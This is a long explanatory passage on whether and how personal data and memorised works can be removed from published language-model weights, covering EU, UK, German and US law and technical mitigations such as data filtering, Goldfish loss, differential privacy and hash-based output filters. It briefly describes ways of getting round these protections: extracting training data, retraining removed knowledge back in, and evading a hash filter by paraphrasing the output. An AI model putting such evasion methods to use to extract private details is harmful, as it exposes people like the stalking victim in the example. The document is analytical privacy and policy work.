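Lindqvist suffers when somebody reads her address. The argument for an API is that the provider controls the model and can immediately stop most people from reading the address. A stalker would have to get past the safeguards without attracting attention, and could lose access at any time. If the weights are published, the stalker can keep trying for years, and can compare the old version with the corrected one to find out what the provider removed.

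Those who favour published weights can reply that this protection lasts only as long as the company maintains it. An update might leave out the filter. If someone steals the weights, or the company publishes them, the filter does not go with them. Lindqvist would have no warning, because she could never check whether her address was still in the weights. If the weights were public, a researcher could discover a failed removal and tell her, and the provider would know that false claims of removal were likely to be exposed.

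For someone in immediate danger, the first argument is much stronger. Finding the address in a published model does not remove it from the copies, while even a crude filter on an API keeps it from most users. The second argument matters more to someone who objects to the company holding the data at all, as noyb does on Holmen's behalf. A filter does not resolve that objection, and neither Holmen nor the regulator can easily find out through an API whether anything else has changed.

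## What does the law ask of a provider that has published weights?

Lindqvist's objection that a company still holds her address has legal force only if holding the weights counts as holding the address. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights fit that definition, her rights to see, correct and erase her data apply to the weights. Otherwise, they apply only to the training data and to the model's inputs and answers.

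### Are weights personal data?

The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg, HmbBfDI, took the narrow view in July 2024. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* argues that a language model stores no personal data. In its example, a typical model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The weights reflect only that "ller" is more likely than some other fragment to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. A fragment such as "ller" doesn't single out anyone, unlike vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses, which exist to single out one car or device and which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data in some circumstances.

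HmbBfDI accepts that researchers have extracted personal details from models, but doubts that this changes the legal position. Under EU case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority thinks extraction may fail that test. An attacker needs expertise, time and the original training data to confirm a match, and may break German law by getting round a provider's safeguards. One published attack cost only $200, but the authority says this paid for 25 million queries and not for the researchers' skill or the nine terabytes of text they used to check the results.

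These arguments are weakest for downloaded models, which have no outside safeguards to get round. Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a Harry Potter novel without needing Meta's training data, because they had the book. The model could recite the novel even though no single token contains it. But the model memorised little of most books, so it would be just as wrong to assume that it holds every address in its training data.

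The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) tells them to assess each model trained on personal data case by case. A model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract the data of any person in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment has to consider every means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

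Publishing the weights makes this requirement harder to satisfy. The EDPB notes that an authority may reach different conclusions about a model that only employees can use and a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways. Measures that keep personal data out of a model's answers may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. A model that withstands well-known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. If an authority cannot confirm from the provider's documents that the measures worked, it can find that the provider has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

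Nolte and colleagues argue that some language models are clearly personal data. A JPEG photograph of a person is personal data even though nobody can see a face in the file's numbers, so the format of the weights should not matter. A user can type a name into a model and get back details about that person, which is impossible with the statistical reports to which Denmark's data protection authority had compared models. Partly wrong information can still be personal data. If a model counts as personal data, uploading it to Hugging Face, downloading it and passing it on each need a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. The most serious breaches of the GDPR carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

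France's data protection authority, CNIL, has come close to this position. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) says that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

### Three forms of distribution

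If an authority decides that a model contains Lindqvist's address and that the provider must erase it under Article 17 of the GDPR, the provider's duties towards other people who have the model depend on how it distributed the weights. In the table, a controller is a person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

| Distribution | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Correct the provider's own model, since users have no copy (Article 17(1)) | The exceptions in Article 17(3), such as freedom of expression |
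| Files sent to known recipients | Tell each recipient about the erasure (Article 19) | Does not apply if this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| Public download | Take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants copies erased (Article 17(2)) | Depends on the available technology and the cost |

The EDPB mentions that Article 19 may require a model's developer to notify a company that deploys it. A provider that has sold its weights to twenty hospitals can write to all of them, and Lindqvist can ask it for their names. A provider that collects an email address before each public download may have this duty too, because it can contact some of the people who have its files. CNIL recommends logging downloads so that notices can reach the right people, but its advice on Article 19 is about training datasets and does not extend the recommendation to models.

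Article 17(2) suits web pages better than weights. In a 2022 case about the telephone directories of the Belgian company Proximus, the Court of Justice held that an authority could order the company to inform search engines that a subscriber wanted his details erased. A search engine can remove a single listing, but a company running a downloaded model would have to replace or delete the whole file to remove one address. The most useful notice would therefore identify the version that people should stop using, without naming Lindqvist.

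Article 17(2) does not require the provider to reach everyone who downloaded the model, nor does it make the provider responsible if a company reads the notice and ignores it. The GDPR does not apply to people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, so a hobbyist running the model at home may have no duty to act on Lindqvist's request. No court or regulator has yet decided which steps are reasonable for published weights.

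Companies that download a model can have duties of their own. According to the EDPB, authorities should consider whether a company checked that the developer had not processed personal data unlawfully. The check should be more thorough when the company's use of the model poses greater risks. A company would find it hard to claim it didn't know about an infringement that a court or authority had publicly found, so a ruling against the provider could affect many businesses that were not part of the case.

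HmbBfDI took the opposite view, writing that the developer alone is responsible for unlawful training and that storing a language model on a company's own server "is not relevant under data protection law". A company that relies on this would still have to handle requests about the model's inputs and answers. But the Hamburg paper is five months older than the EDPB's opinion, so it is a risky basis for keeping a disputed model. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) extends the duties to distributors and deployers of any model that is not anonymous, and says that CNIL will publish separate guidance on who must do what.

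### Finding one person in a model

A provider may not know whether its model contains Lindqvist's address. CNIL accepts that the provider may be unable to identify her in the weights, but says it should then tell her, where possible, what information would help. She could send the provider prompts that make the model produce the address. If the provider still has the training data, it can search that first and then test whether the model memorised what it finds.

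When the tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may still have memorised their data. This is sensible because removed information has often survived tests. When a test is positive, the provider also has to consider whether the model guessed the answer or took it from an attached web search.

### Can a provider refuse to retrain?

CNIL allows a provider to weigh the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do against the cost and difficulty of retraining. For example, if a language model correctly describes the roles of public figures and one of them asks to be erased from it, the provider may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. But if an insurance model reveals how much a claimant received in a settlement, the provider must in principle offer the claimant a solution. The case of a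 private person hiding from a stalker is more like the claimant's.

If the provider retrains, it can deal with many requests at once. It normally has a month to respond to each person, and can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. CNIL suggests using output filters until the next retraining, or as a longer-term substitute if retraining would be disproportionate. It prefers filters that detect and mask personal details in general to filters based on a list of people who have objected, partly because such a list can help an outsider work out who is on it.

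Filtering hardly works as a substitute for retraining when the weights are open, since users can leave the filter out. CNIL accepts filters only if they are effective and people cannot get round them, and it expects the provider to make sure that someone puts them in place. It does not spell out what this means for open weights. One reading is that a provider of open weights has less excuse not to retrain, since it has no adequate cheaper alternative. Another is that retraining is less proportionate for that provider, because it would not change the copies people already have.

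After retraining, the provider should give users the new version. CNIL suggests requiring them by contract, where needed, to keep up with new releases. A licence can include such a term, but someone has to enforce it. CNIL also wants the provider to encourage people who have earlier versions to delete or replace them.

The opposing view is that Article 17 can require retraining regardless of cost. noyb has asked for something close to this in Holmen's case. The article's wording gives this view some support. Article 17(1) requires erasure "without undue delay" when one of its grounds applies, and the exceptions in Article 17(3) cover matters such as free expression, legal duties and research, but not expense. Cost appears only in Article 17(2), on informing other controllers, which suggests that the drafters did not intend it to limit erasure itself.

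Nolte and colleagues make the related point that the law still applies when compliance is difficult in practice. But they do not conclude that every provider must retrain, and they suggest that filtering answers might be enough for some.

CNIL reaches its more lenient position by treating most erasure requests as the result of an objection. Under the GDPR, a provider can reject an objection if it has compelling legitimate grounds that outweigh the person's interests. This argument is fair when the original training was lawful, but weaker when the provider had no legal basis for using the data, because Article 17(1)(d) separately requires the erasure of unlawfully processed data and contains no such balancing test.

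The EDPB says that an authority that finds unlawful training can impose a fine, order the erasure of some or all of the dataset, or order the erasure of the model. The authority has to consider whether a measure is proportionate, including whether it is technically and financially feasible, and whether a measure such as retraining would correct the violation. A provider that trained its model lawfully therefore has a reasonable case against retraining for a single request. If the training was unlawful, the provider depends on the regulator choosing a less severe remedy.

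An erasure order addressed to the provider would not automatically bind every company that has a copy of the model. The EDPB treats a company that acquires a model and processes personal data with it as a separate controller, and authorities must assess that company's conduct separately. No European authority is known to have ordered a provider to erase a model whose weights were already public, so the effect of such an order on the copies is untested.

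### Do the weights contain copies of protected works?

Copyright law raises a similar question about what the weights contain. Courts in London and Munich answered it within a week of each other in November 2025.

In the London case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette. It kept a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy" of a work. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible. The remaining question was whether the model was an infringing copy.

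The judge decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights had never contained or stored Getty's pictures. She rejected Getty's argument that it was enough for Stability to have copied the pictures while making the model. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes a passage saying that an article "ceases to be an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy". On that reasoning, a model that did contain a protected work would stop being an infringing copy if the work were actually removed, but not if it were merely suppressed.

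In the Munich case, GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, which were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court did not think it mattered how memorisation works in detail. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, memorisation can be shown if a model repeatedly gives the same or largely similar text in response to simple prompts, with no web search.

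The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, since both courts asked whether the model contained the work. The London judge found that one image generator did not contain Getty's pictures, and the Munich judges found that two language models did contain certain lyrics. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* reads the London decision as protecting people who import a model only if its weights do not store the work. Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce a whole novel, would be a harder case for the London court, because it would have to decide whether weights that can produce a text "store" it when the file contains no readable copy.

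### The appeals

Neither ruling is final. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that in December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on secondary infringement. According to Tobitt, she said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, published in the week of the hearing, reports that the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026.

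OpenAI's case is on appeal before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The appeal was still open on 31 July 2026, when the regional court ruled largely in GEMA's favour in a second case, against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the German music site laut.de, reports that the Suno case concerned six songs and that the judgment is not final either.

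The EU's Court of Justice may also influence the outcome. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. But a ruling on a model's answers might not settle whether a file of weights is itself a copy.

### What the copyright rulings mean for people with copies

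If the London ruling stands, someone in the UK who has Stable Diffusion on a disk does not have an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. If Getty gets it overturned, publishing weights could become riskier than hosting a model. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability brings weights into the UK only for the downloadable version, while the web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe.

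Even then, many people with copies would have a defence. UK law exempts imports for private and domestic use, and other importers are liable only if they know or have reason to believe that the article is an infringing copy. A provider's announcement that it had removed a particular book could give companies that reason, which would weaken the position of a business that kept the old version.

In the Munich court's view, each copy of the weights is also a copy of any work the model has memorised. A company that downloads such a model to a server in Germany would be reproducing the work, and one that uploads it again would be distributing the work. Hogan Lovells reports that the court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. The order binds only OpenAI, which ran these models on its own systems, but the reasoning would apply equally to a downloaded file. German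 law allows some private copying, but not from an obviously unlawful source.

The Munich court acknowledged that training data is hard to remove from a model, but still held providers responsible for preventing further infringement. Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* suggests filters, licences and retraining future versions as ways to comply. A filter would stop a model from reciting the lyrics but leave the copy the court found in the weights. A licence would solve that problem without removing the copy, if it covered both the provider and people who download the model.

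Neither case was about someone who had only downloaded a model, and no court has yet ruled on whether that person infringes copyright by keeping it.

### Recalling a model under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly gives the European Commission the power to recall models. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to meet their basic duties.

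The Act does not separately define the recall of a model. It defines the recall of an AI system as a measure to get the system returned to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A provider could do the equivalent for a model offered through an API by switching it off, but with published weights it could only take down its own files and ask others to delete their copies. Article 93 is addressed to providers, so it does not by itself oblige anyone else to delete a copy.

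The power would also be unlikely to help Lindqvist. Systemic risk means harm on a large scale, and a provider's basic duties concern matters such as documentation, a summary of the training data and a policy for respecting copyright. The Commission would more plausibly act against a provider that persistently ignored copyright than over one person's address. It is not known to have asked any provider to recall published weights.

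### Deletion orders in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models as well as data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, required the company to delete facial recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

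The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid comes closest to requiring a recall. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. It agreed to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Rite Aid could contact those third parties because it knew which companies it had dealt with, whereas a provider of open weights usually has no list of who has its weights.

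All three companies settled, so no court ruled in these cases on how far the FTC's power extends. None of the cases involved a model that the public could download. The orders make it plausible that the FTC would require a provider to destroy its own copies of unlawfully trained weights, but the agency has not said what the provider would have to do about copies that others have downloaded.

### California's AB 1008

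California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A company in California would therefore struggle to argue, as the Hamburg authority does, that information stops being personal once training has turned it into numbers.

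The amendment does not say whether a model is "capable" of outputting something if it does so only after being modified. For example, a model that has unlearned Lindqvist's address may never give it in answer to an ordinary question, but may do so after 4-bit rounding or a few steps of further training.

The rest of the Act limits what Lindqvist could demand. Its right to deletion covers only information a business collected from the consumer, and its definition of personal information excludes much publicly available information. An address that a provider scraped from a public web page could fall outside the right for either reason.

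A business that must delete information must also notify third parties to whom it sold or shared that information, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The Act defines selling as an exchange for money or something else of value, and sharing as disclosure for a form of targeted advertising, so offering weights as a free download may be neither. No California court or regulator has yet ruled on whether the duty to notify covers people who downloaded a model.

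## What can a provider do before and after release?

A provider has the most control over a model before anyone else has the weights. It can then change the training data, the training method and the release date without asking anyone. After release it can still offer filters, new versions and licence terms, but these protect Lindqvist only if the people who hold copies use or follow them.

### Filtering and deduplicating the training data

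A model cannot memorise a document that is not in its training data, so the most thorough measure is to delete unwanted text before training. This text is hard to find among hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to find and remove it for a hazardous area of biology. Software searched every document for words typical of the subject, and the roughly 92% that were not flagged went straight into the training data. A small classifier then sorted the rest into documents to keep and to delete. It used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

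The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models had little knowledge of the subject but scored as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. This effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on texts about the subject. Such training usually undoes methods that adjust a finished model, including most defences against relearning, within a few hundred steps. The main limit of filtering is that the model can still use information from the prompt or a search tool.

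This kind of gap in a model's knowledge is even more useful for protecting personal data. Anyone can collect textbooks and teach a model biology again, but a stalker would already need to know Lindqvist's address to train a model on it.

Deciding what to delete is much harder. Certain words mark a text as biology, but nothing in "Mara Lindqvist lives at 14 Alder Lane" shows that she will later object to it. Software can find email addresses and bank account numbers by their format, but if it deleted every sentence that linked a person to a place, the model would lose much of what it could learn from news and biography. Even for biology, the stricter of O'Brien and colleagues' filters, which skipped the classifier, removed more than 8% of all documents.

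Deduplication deletes repeated copies of the same text from the training data without anyone having to judge the content. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on deduplicated data recited memorised text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. The provider therefore gives up very little, but the software has to find near-copies as well as exact ones, and it leaves one copy of each text for the model to learn from.

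### Leaving gaps in what the model learns

In ordinary training, the model predicts every token of a passage, and each mistake changes the weights. The Goldfish loss ignores the model's predictions for some of the tokens. The model still reads those tokens when it predicts later ones, but it isn't trained to produce them. If someone later asks it to continue the passage, it has to guess the ignored tokens, and a wrong guess can lead it away from the original text.

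The gaps have to fall in the same places each time the passage appears. If the software chose them at random, a model that saw fifty copies would eventually learn every token from one copy or another. Hans and colleagues (2024), who proposed the method in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, therefore calculate a hash from the few tokens before each position:

skip token t if hash(the h tokens before t) falls in the lowest 1/k of its range

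The same preceding tokens always give the same hash, so the software skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. On average it skips one token in k. In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating the set 100 times. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training, but none when they skipped one token in four.

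The largest test of the Goldfish loss so far is Apertus, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion weights that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of text repeated 128 times in the training data, without making the models worse at other tasks.

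Apertus skips one token in 50. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), this prevents the model from memorising any sequence longer than 50 tokens word for word. That is too strong, because 50 is only the average distance between gaps. If each token has a 2% chance of being a gap, the chance that a stretch of n tokens has none is:

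0.98ⁿ

This is about 36% for 50 tokens and about 13% for 100 tokens. The model may also guess a skipped token correctly, especially a common word such as "of", and continue the passage. Near-copies weaken the method further. If a website changes one word of an article, the hashes just after that word change too, so the model skips different tokens there and can learn from one version tokens that it skipped in the other.

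The Goldfish loss works much better for novels than for addresses. A sentence of ten tokens, such as the one about Lindqvist, has an 82% chance of containing no gap. Apertus relies more on filtering to protect personal details. Its developers removed personal information that their software could recognise. They also left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including pages collected from those sites as far back as 2013.

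### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. At each training step, the software calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. The noise hides much of the small effect that each example still has.

The best-known language model trained this way from the start is VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights that Google published in September 2025. Its guarantee has the same form as the one for certified unlearning, but compares training with and without one sequence of text. No outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other, apart from a small extra difference, δ. For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 and δ is about one in ten billion. Suppose a model trained without Lindqvist's address would guess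 it correctly one time in a million. If the address appeared in a single training sequence, the chance could rise to at most about 7.4 in a million, because e² is about 7.4.

The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. If an address appears in three sequences, the ratio can rise to e⁶, or about 400. If it appears in ten, the ratio can rise to e²⁰, or almost 500 million, and the guarantee is worthless. These are worst cases, and the model may leak much less, but a provider should deduplicate its data first because repetition weakens the guarantee.

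VaultGemma would be statistically similar to a model retrained without any single training sequence. If Google received a request to remove information that appears in only one sequence, it could therefore leave the weights unchanged and still meet the definition of certified unlearning with an ε of 2. Google also prompted the model with 50 tokens at a time from its training documents, checked whether it produced the next 50, and found no detectable memorisation.

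Differentially private training lowers a model's quality. Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2. Because of the added noise, training also needs much larger batches, and so more computation, to reach a given quality. A company could accept these drawbacks for a small model trained on hospital letters, but the method would be a poor choice for a provider that wants to compete with the best open-weight models.

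### Serving the model through an API first

A provider can also run the model on its own computers for a few months before it publishes the weights. If users find that the model recites private records, the provider can retrain it before anyone else has a copy. The delay costs the provider money for servers and gives competitors time to publish first.

Nobody seems to have measured how many problems providers catch by delaying the release of a model's weights, but past cases suggest that a few months is often too short. OpenAI released the four sizes of GPT-2 in stages from February to November 2019, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse along the way. More than a year after the largest version came out, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (December 2020) that it could recite people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.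 Thiel's report on the child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B came out more than a year after Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on images from that dataset.

API users also see little beyond the model's answers. They cannot round the weights or run a full relearning test, so they could miss information that the published files would reveal. A provider that delays publication should therefore also give the weights to a few outside testers under contract. If the testers find a problem, only a few people must delete their copies.

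### The filter that Apertus promised

Once the weights are public, every further measure depends on someone else.

| Measure | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|
| A filter file to download | Everyone who runs the model |
| Corrected weights | Everyone who runs the model, and everyone who has built another model from it |
| A licence term requiring the latest version | Users, or a court if they refuse |
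| Automatic updates | Users who stay online and leave the updates switched on |
| A stored unlearning change | The maker of each derived model |

The developers of Apertus planned for deletion requests from the start. In the first version's usage policy, quoted in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus*, the Swiss National AI Institute promises to "regularly provide a file with hash values for download" that reflects the deletion requests it has received. Users can apply the file as an output filter to remove personal data from the model's answers. The institute strongly advises them to download and apply it every six months, but does not require them to. The policy also makes each user an independent controller of any personal data they process, with their own duties under data protection law.

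The institute publishes hashes because a plain list of the names and addresses that people wanted removed would expose them. The filter can calculate the hash of each phrase in an answer and check whether it is on the list. An answer of 500 words contains 3,972 phrases of one to eight words, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second.

But a hash matches only identical text. Suppose the file contains the hash of "14 Alder Lane", and the filter ignores capital letters and punctuation before it calculates each hash. It would treat these answers as follows:

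| Answer | Blocked? |
|---|---|
| She lives at 14 Alder Lane. | Yes |
| She lives at 14, ALDER LANE. | Yes |
| She lives at 14 Alder Ln. | No |
| She lives at number fourteen, Alder Lane. | No |
| Her house is on Alder Lane, between 12 and 16. | No |
| The bakery is at 14 Alder Lane, in another town. | Yes, by mistake |

Someone looking for the address could ask the model to write all numbers as words. The institute could add hashes for common variants, but not for every paraphrase or translation. If it listed Lindqvist's name instead, the filter would block answers about everyone who shares it, as happened with the name David Mayer in ChatGPT. A classifier that detects meaning could catch more paraphrases, but it would need the information that the hash conceals.

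The file could also reveal who had asked for a deletion, because anyone who suspected that Lindqvist was on the list could hash her address and check. If the data had few possible values, someone could hash them all without suspecting anyone in particular. There are only a billion nine-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics processor can calculate a common type of hash for all of them in about a second. The institute could choose a hash that is deliberately slow to calculate. If each took a tenth of a second, hashing every phone number on one processor would take about three years, but filtering the 500-word answer would take more than six minutes, and checking a single suspected address would still be easy.

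### What happened to the filter

None of these problems has come up in practice, because the institute had not released a filter by late July 2026, almost eleven months after it published the model. The page for the first version, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, still stated "Currently no output filter is provided" and advised users to check back regularly. One of the 23 datasets that the Swiss AI Initiative listed on Hugging Face in April 2026 had "hashes" in its name, but it appears to belong to a test for copyrighted text and was last updated in July 2025, before Apertus came out.

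The institute may have had little to put in a filter. It has not announced how many people have asked it to delete their data, and it may have received no valid requests. But a user who followed the advice and returned after six months would have found no filter to download.

The plan changed with Apertus 1.5. The institute says it made the new version available in the EU on 14 July 2026, and Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reported the release on 29 July. The page for the smaller model, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, also states that the model has no output filter, but no longer tells users to expect one. The developers now aim to handle deletion requests by updating the filters on their training data and publishing new weights at least twice a year. They strongly advise users to download the new weights every six months.

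New weights could in principle remove the information from the model. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that filtering answers does not, and see it as an emergency measure at most. But better data filters can achieve only so much in version 1.5, because the developers continued training version 1.0's weights instead of starting from scratch. They added two trillion tokens to the larger model's original 15 trillion and four trillion to the smaller one's. If version 1.0 had memorised Lindqvist's address, version 1.5 started with the address in its weights. Deleting the address from the new data would only keep the model from being trained on it again. Further training on other text might weaken the memory, but is not guaranteed to.

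According to the Swiss National AI Institute, version 1.5 used the same filter for personal information as version 1.0 and the same list of websites that had opted out. To honour a deletion request fully in later versions, the developers would have to retrain the model from a point before it was trained on the data, or add an unlearning step and show that it worked.

Removing data after training is easier for Apertus than for most models, because its developers have published the training data, the code and snapshots of the weights from during training. Anyone can check whether a document was in the data. If a record first appeared after 14 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, the developers could go back to a snapshot from just before that point and repeat the rest of training without it. That would be exact unlearning with about a fifteenth of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.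 If the record or a near-copy appeared early on, they would save almost no compute. The snapshots taken after the record appeared are also public, and each of them could contain it too.

### Getting the new version to users

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026 (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). There are probably fewer users than downloads, but the developers clearly cannot reach every copy.

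After release, a provider can contact some of the people who have a copy of the model. Anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 from its official page has to agree to the usage policy and share an email address and username. But the Apache 2.0 licence lets people pass the files on. A commenter in the forum thread argues that someone who gets an unmodified copy from another user has to comply only with the licence and never needs to accept the policy. That person might not see the advice about updates, and the developers would not have their email address.

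Anyone who has built on the old weights would also have to do more than download the new ones. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) mentions several such users. The Swiss canton of Ticino runs a translation service on Apertus for sensitive government documents, and the news site Bajour runs the model on its own computers to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Both would have to test the new version with their own software before switching. EPFL researchers trained a family of medical models, MeditronFO, from Apertus and would have to repeat that training on the new weights. The Apertus team would have similar work to do for the 16 compact models it made through quantization and distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs.

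### Licences that require the latest version

A provider could make updating the model a condition of the licence. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, under which Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released in 2022, requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". It also reserves the licensor's right to update the model electronically or restrict its use remotely, although the licensor has no technical means of doing either once a user has downloaded the weights.

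Few users seem to have updated because of the term. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after filtering sexual images out of its training data. Almost two years later, version 1.5 was still the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face. Users could argue that the licence did not oblige them to switch, because Runway, not Stability AI, had published version 1.5. Many also preferred the older model's pictures. To enforce the term, a licensor would have to find each user, show that updating was a reasonable effort and go to court. It would also need a corrected version to offer, and Runway withdrew version 1.5 without publishing one.

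The Stack is a collection of source code for training language models. BigCode, the research project behind it, lets programmers check whether their code is included and ask for its removal. To download The Stack, people must log in and agree to update their copy to the most recent version that BigCode specifies. BigCode promises to email them when that version changes. This depends on the cooperation of everyone with a copy, but updating the collection is easier than replacing a model because they can delete the removed files and keep the rest.

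The term applies to the data, not to models already trained on it. If a company trained a model on an early version of The Stack and then updated its copy, the removed code could still be in the model's weights. Before training its own StarCoder model, BigCode reduced this problem by excluding code whose owners had opted out. Honoring later requests would have required another training run.

### Automatic updates

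A provider can update some users' copies of a model by uploading corrected weights under the old name. People commonly run a model by giving a program the model's name on Hugging Face. When the computer is online, the program checks the repository and downloads any files the provider has replaced, so these users get the corrected weights without having to do anything.

The method fails for people who work offline, keep their own copy or tell the program to use a fixed version. Companies and researchers have good reasons to fix the version, because an unannounced update could change their results or break their product. An automatic system would also attract attackers, who could use it to send altered weights to every user at once.

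Apertus does not use this route. Its developers gave version 1.5 a new name and left the first version online, so programs that request the first version still get it. In late July 2026, the page for the larger original model showed 528 downloads in the previous month. Keeping the old files helps researchers who need to repeat an experiment, but new users can still download weights that the developers advise people to replace.

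### Passing an unlearning change to derived models

Releasing a corrected version of a model does not help a company that has already trained the original further to summarise emails, because switching would erase that work. K-FADE, McKinney and colleagues' method for suppressing unwanted outputs, may avoid this problem, because the change it makes to the original model's weights can also be added to those of a derived model. For example, suppose unlearning lowered a weight from 0.50 to 0.47, and the company's training had raised its copy of that weight from 0.50 to 0.56. Adding the correction of −0.03 to the company's copy gives 0.53, which preserves the company's own change of 0.06.

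McKinney and colleagues tested this on a model with seven billion weights. Unlearning had reduced its accuracy on four-option questions about a hazardous subject from 64% to 30%, close to guessing, and lowered its general knowledge score by about one percentage point. Training the model on related texts for only 200 steps restored almost all of its accuracy. With two other unlearning methods, training on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored the knowledge. Adding the stored change again partly reversed the recovery in accuracy, even in a model that the researchers had retrained on the removed texts themselves.

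A provider of open weights could publish the stored change. The company that summarises emails could then add it to its model without any training and without receiving the data being removed. The file would be smaller than the model because K-FADE changes only some of the weights. The company would need to have kept the original arrangement of weights, and it should add the change before rounding them. Rounding could still erase part of the change, and the company would have to test its own model afterwards.

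McKinney and colleagues do not recommend their method as a defence for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the removed knowledge back in. The method could still help makers of derived models who want to honour a deletion request. The provider would first have to find these makers, which may be impossible if they never named the parent model.
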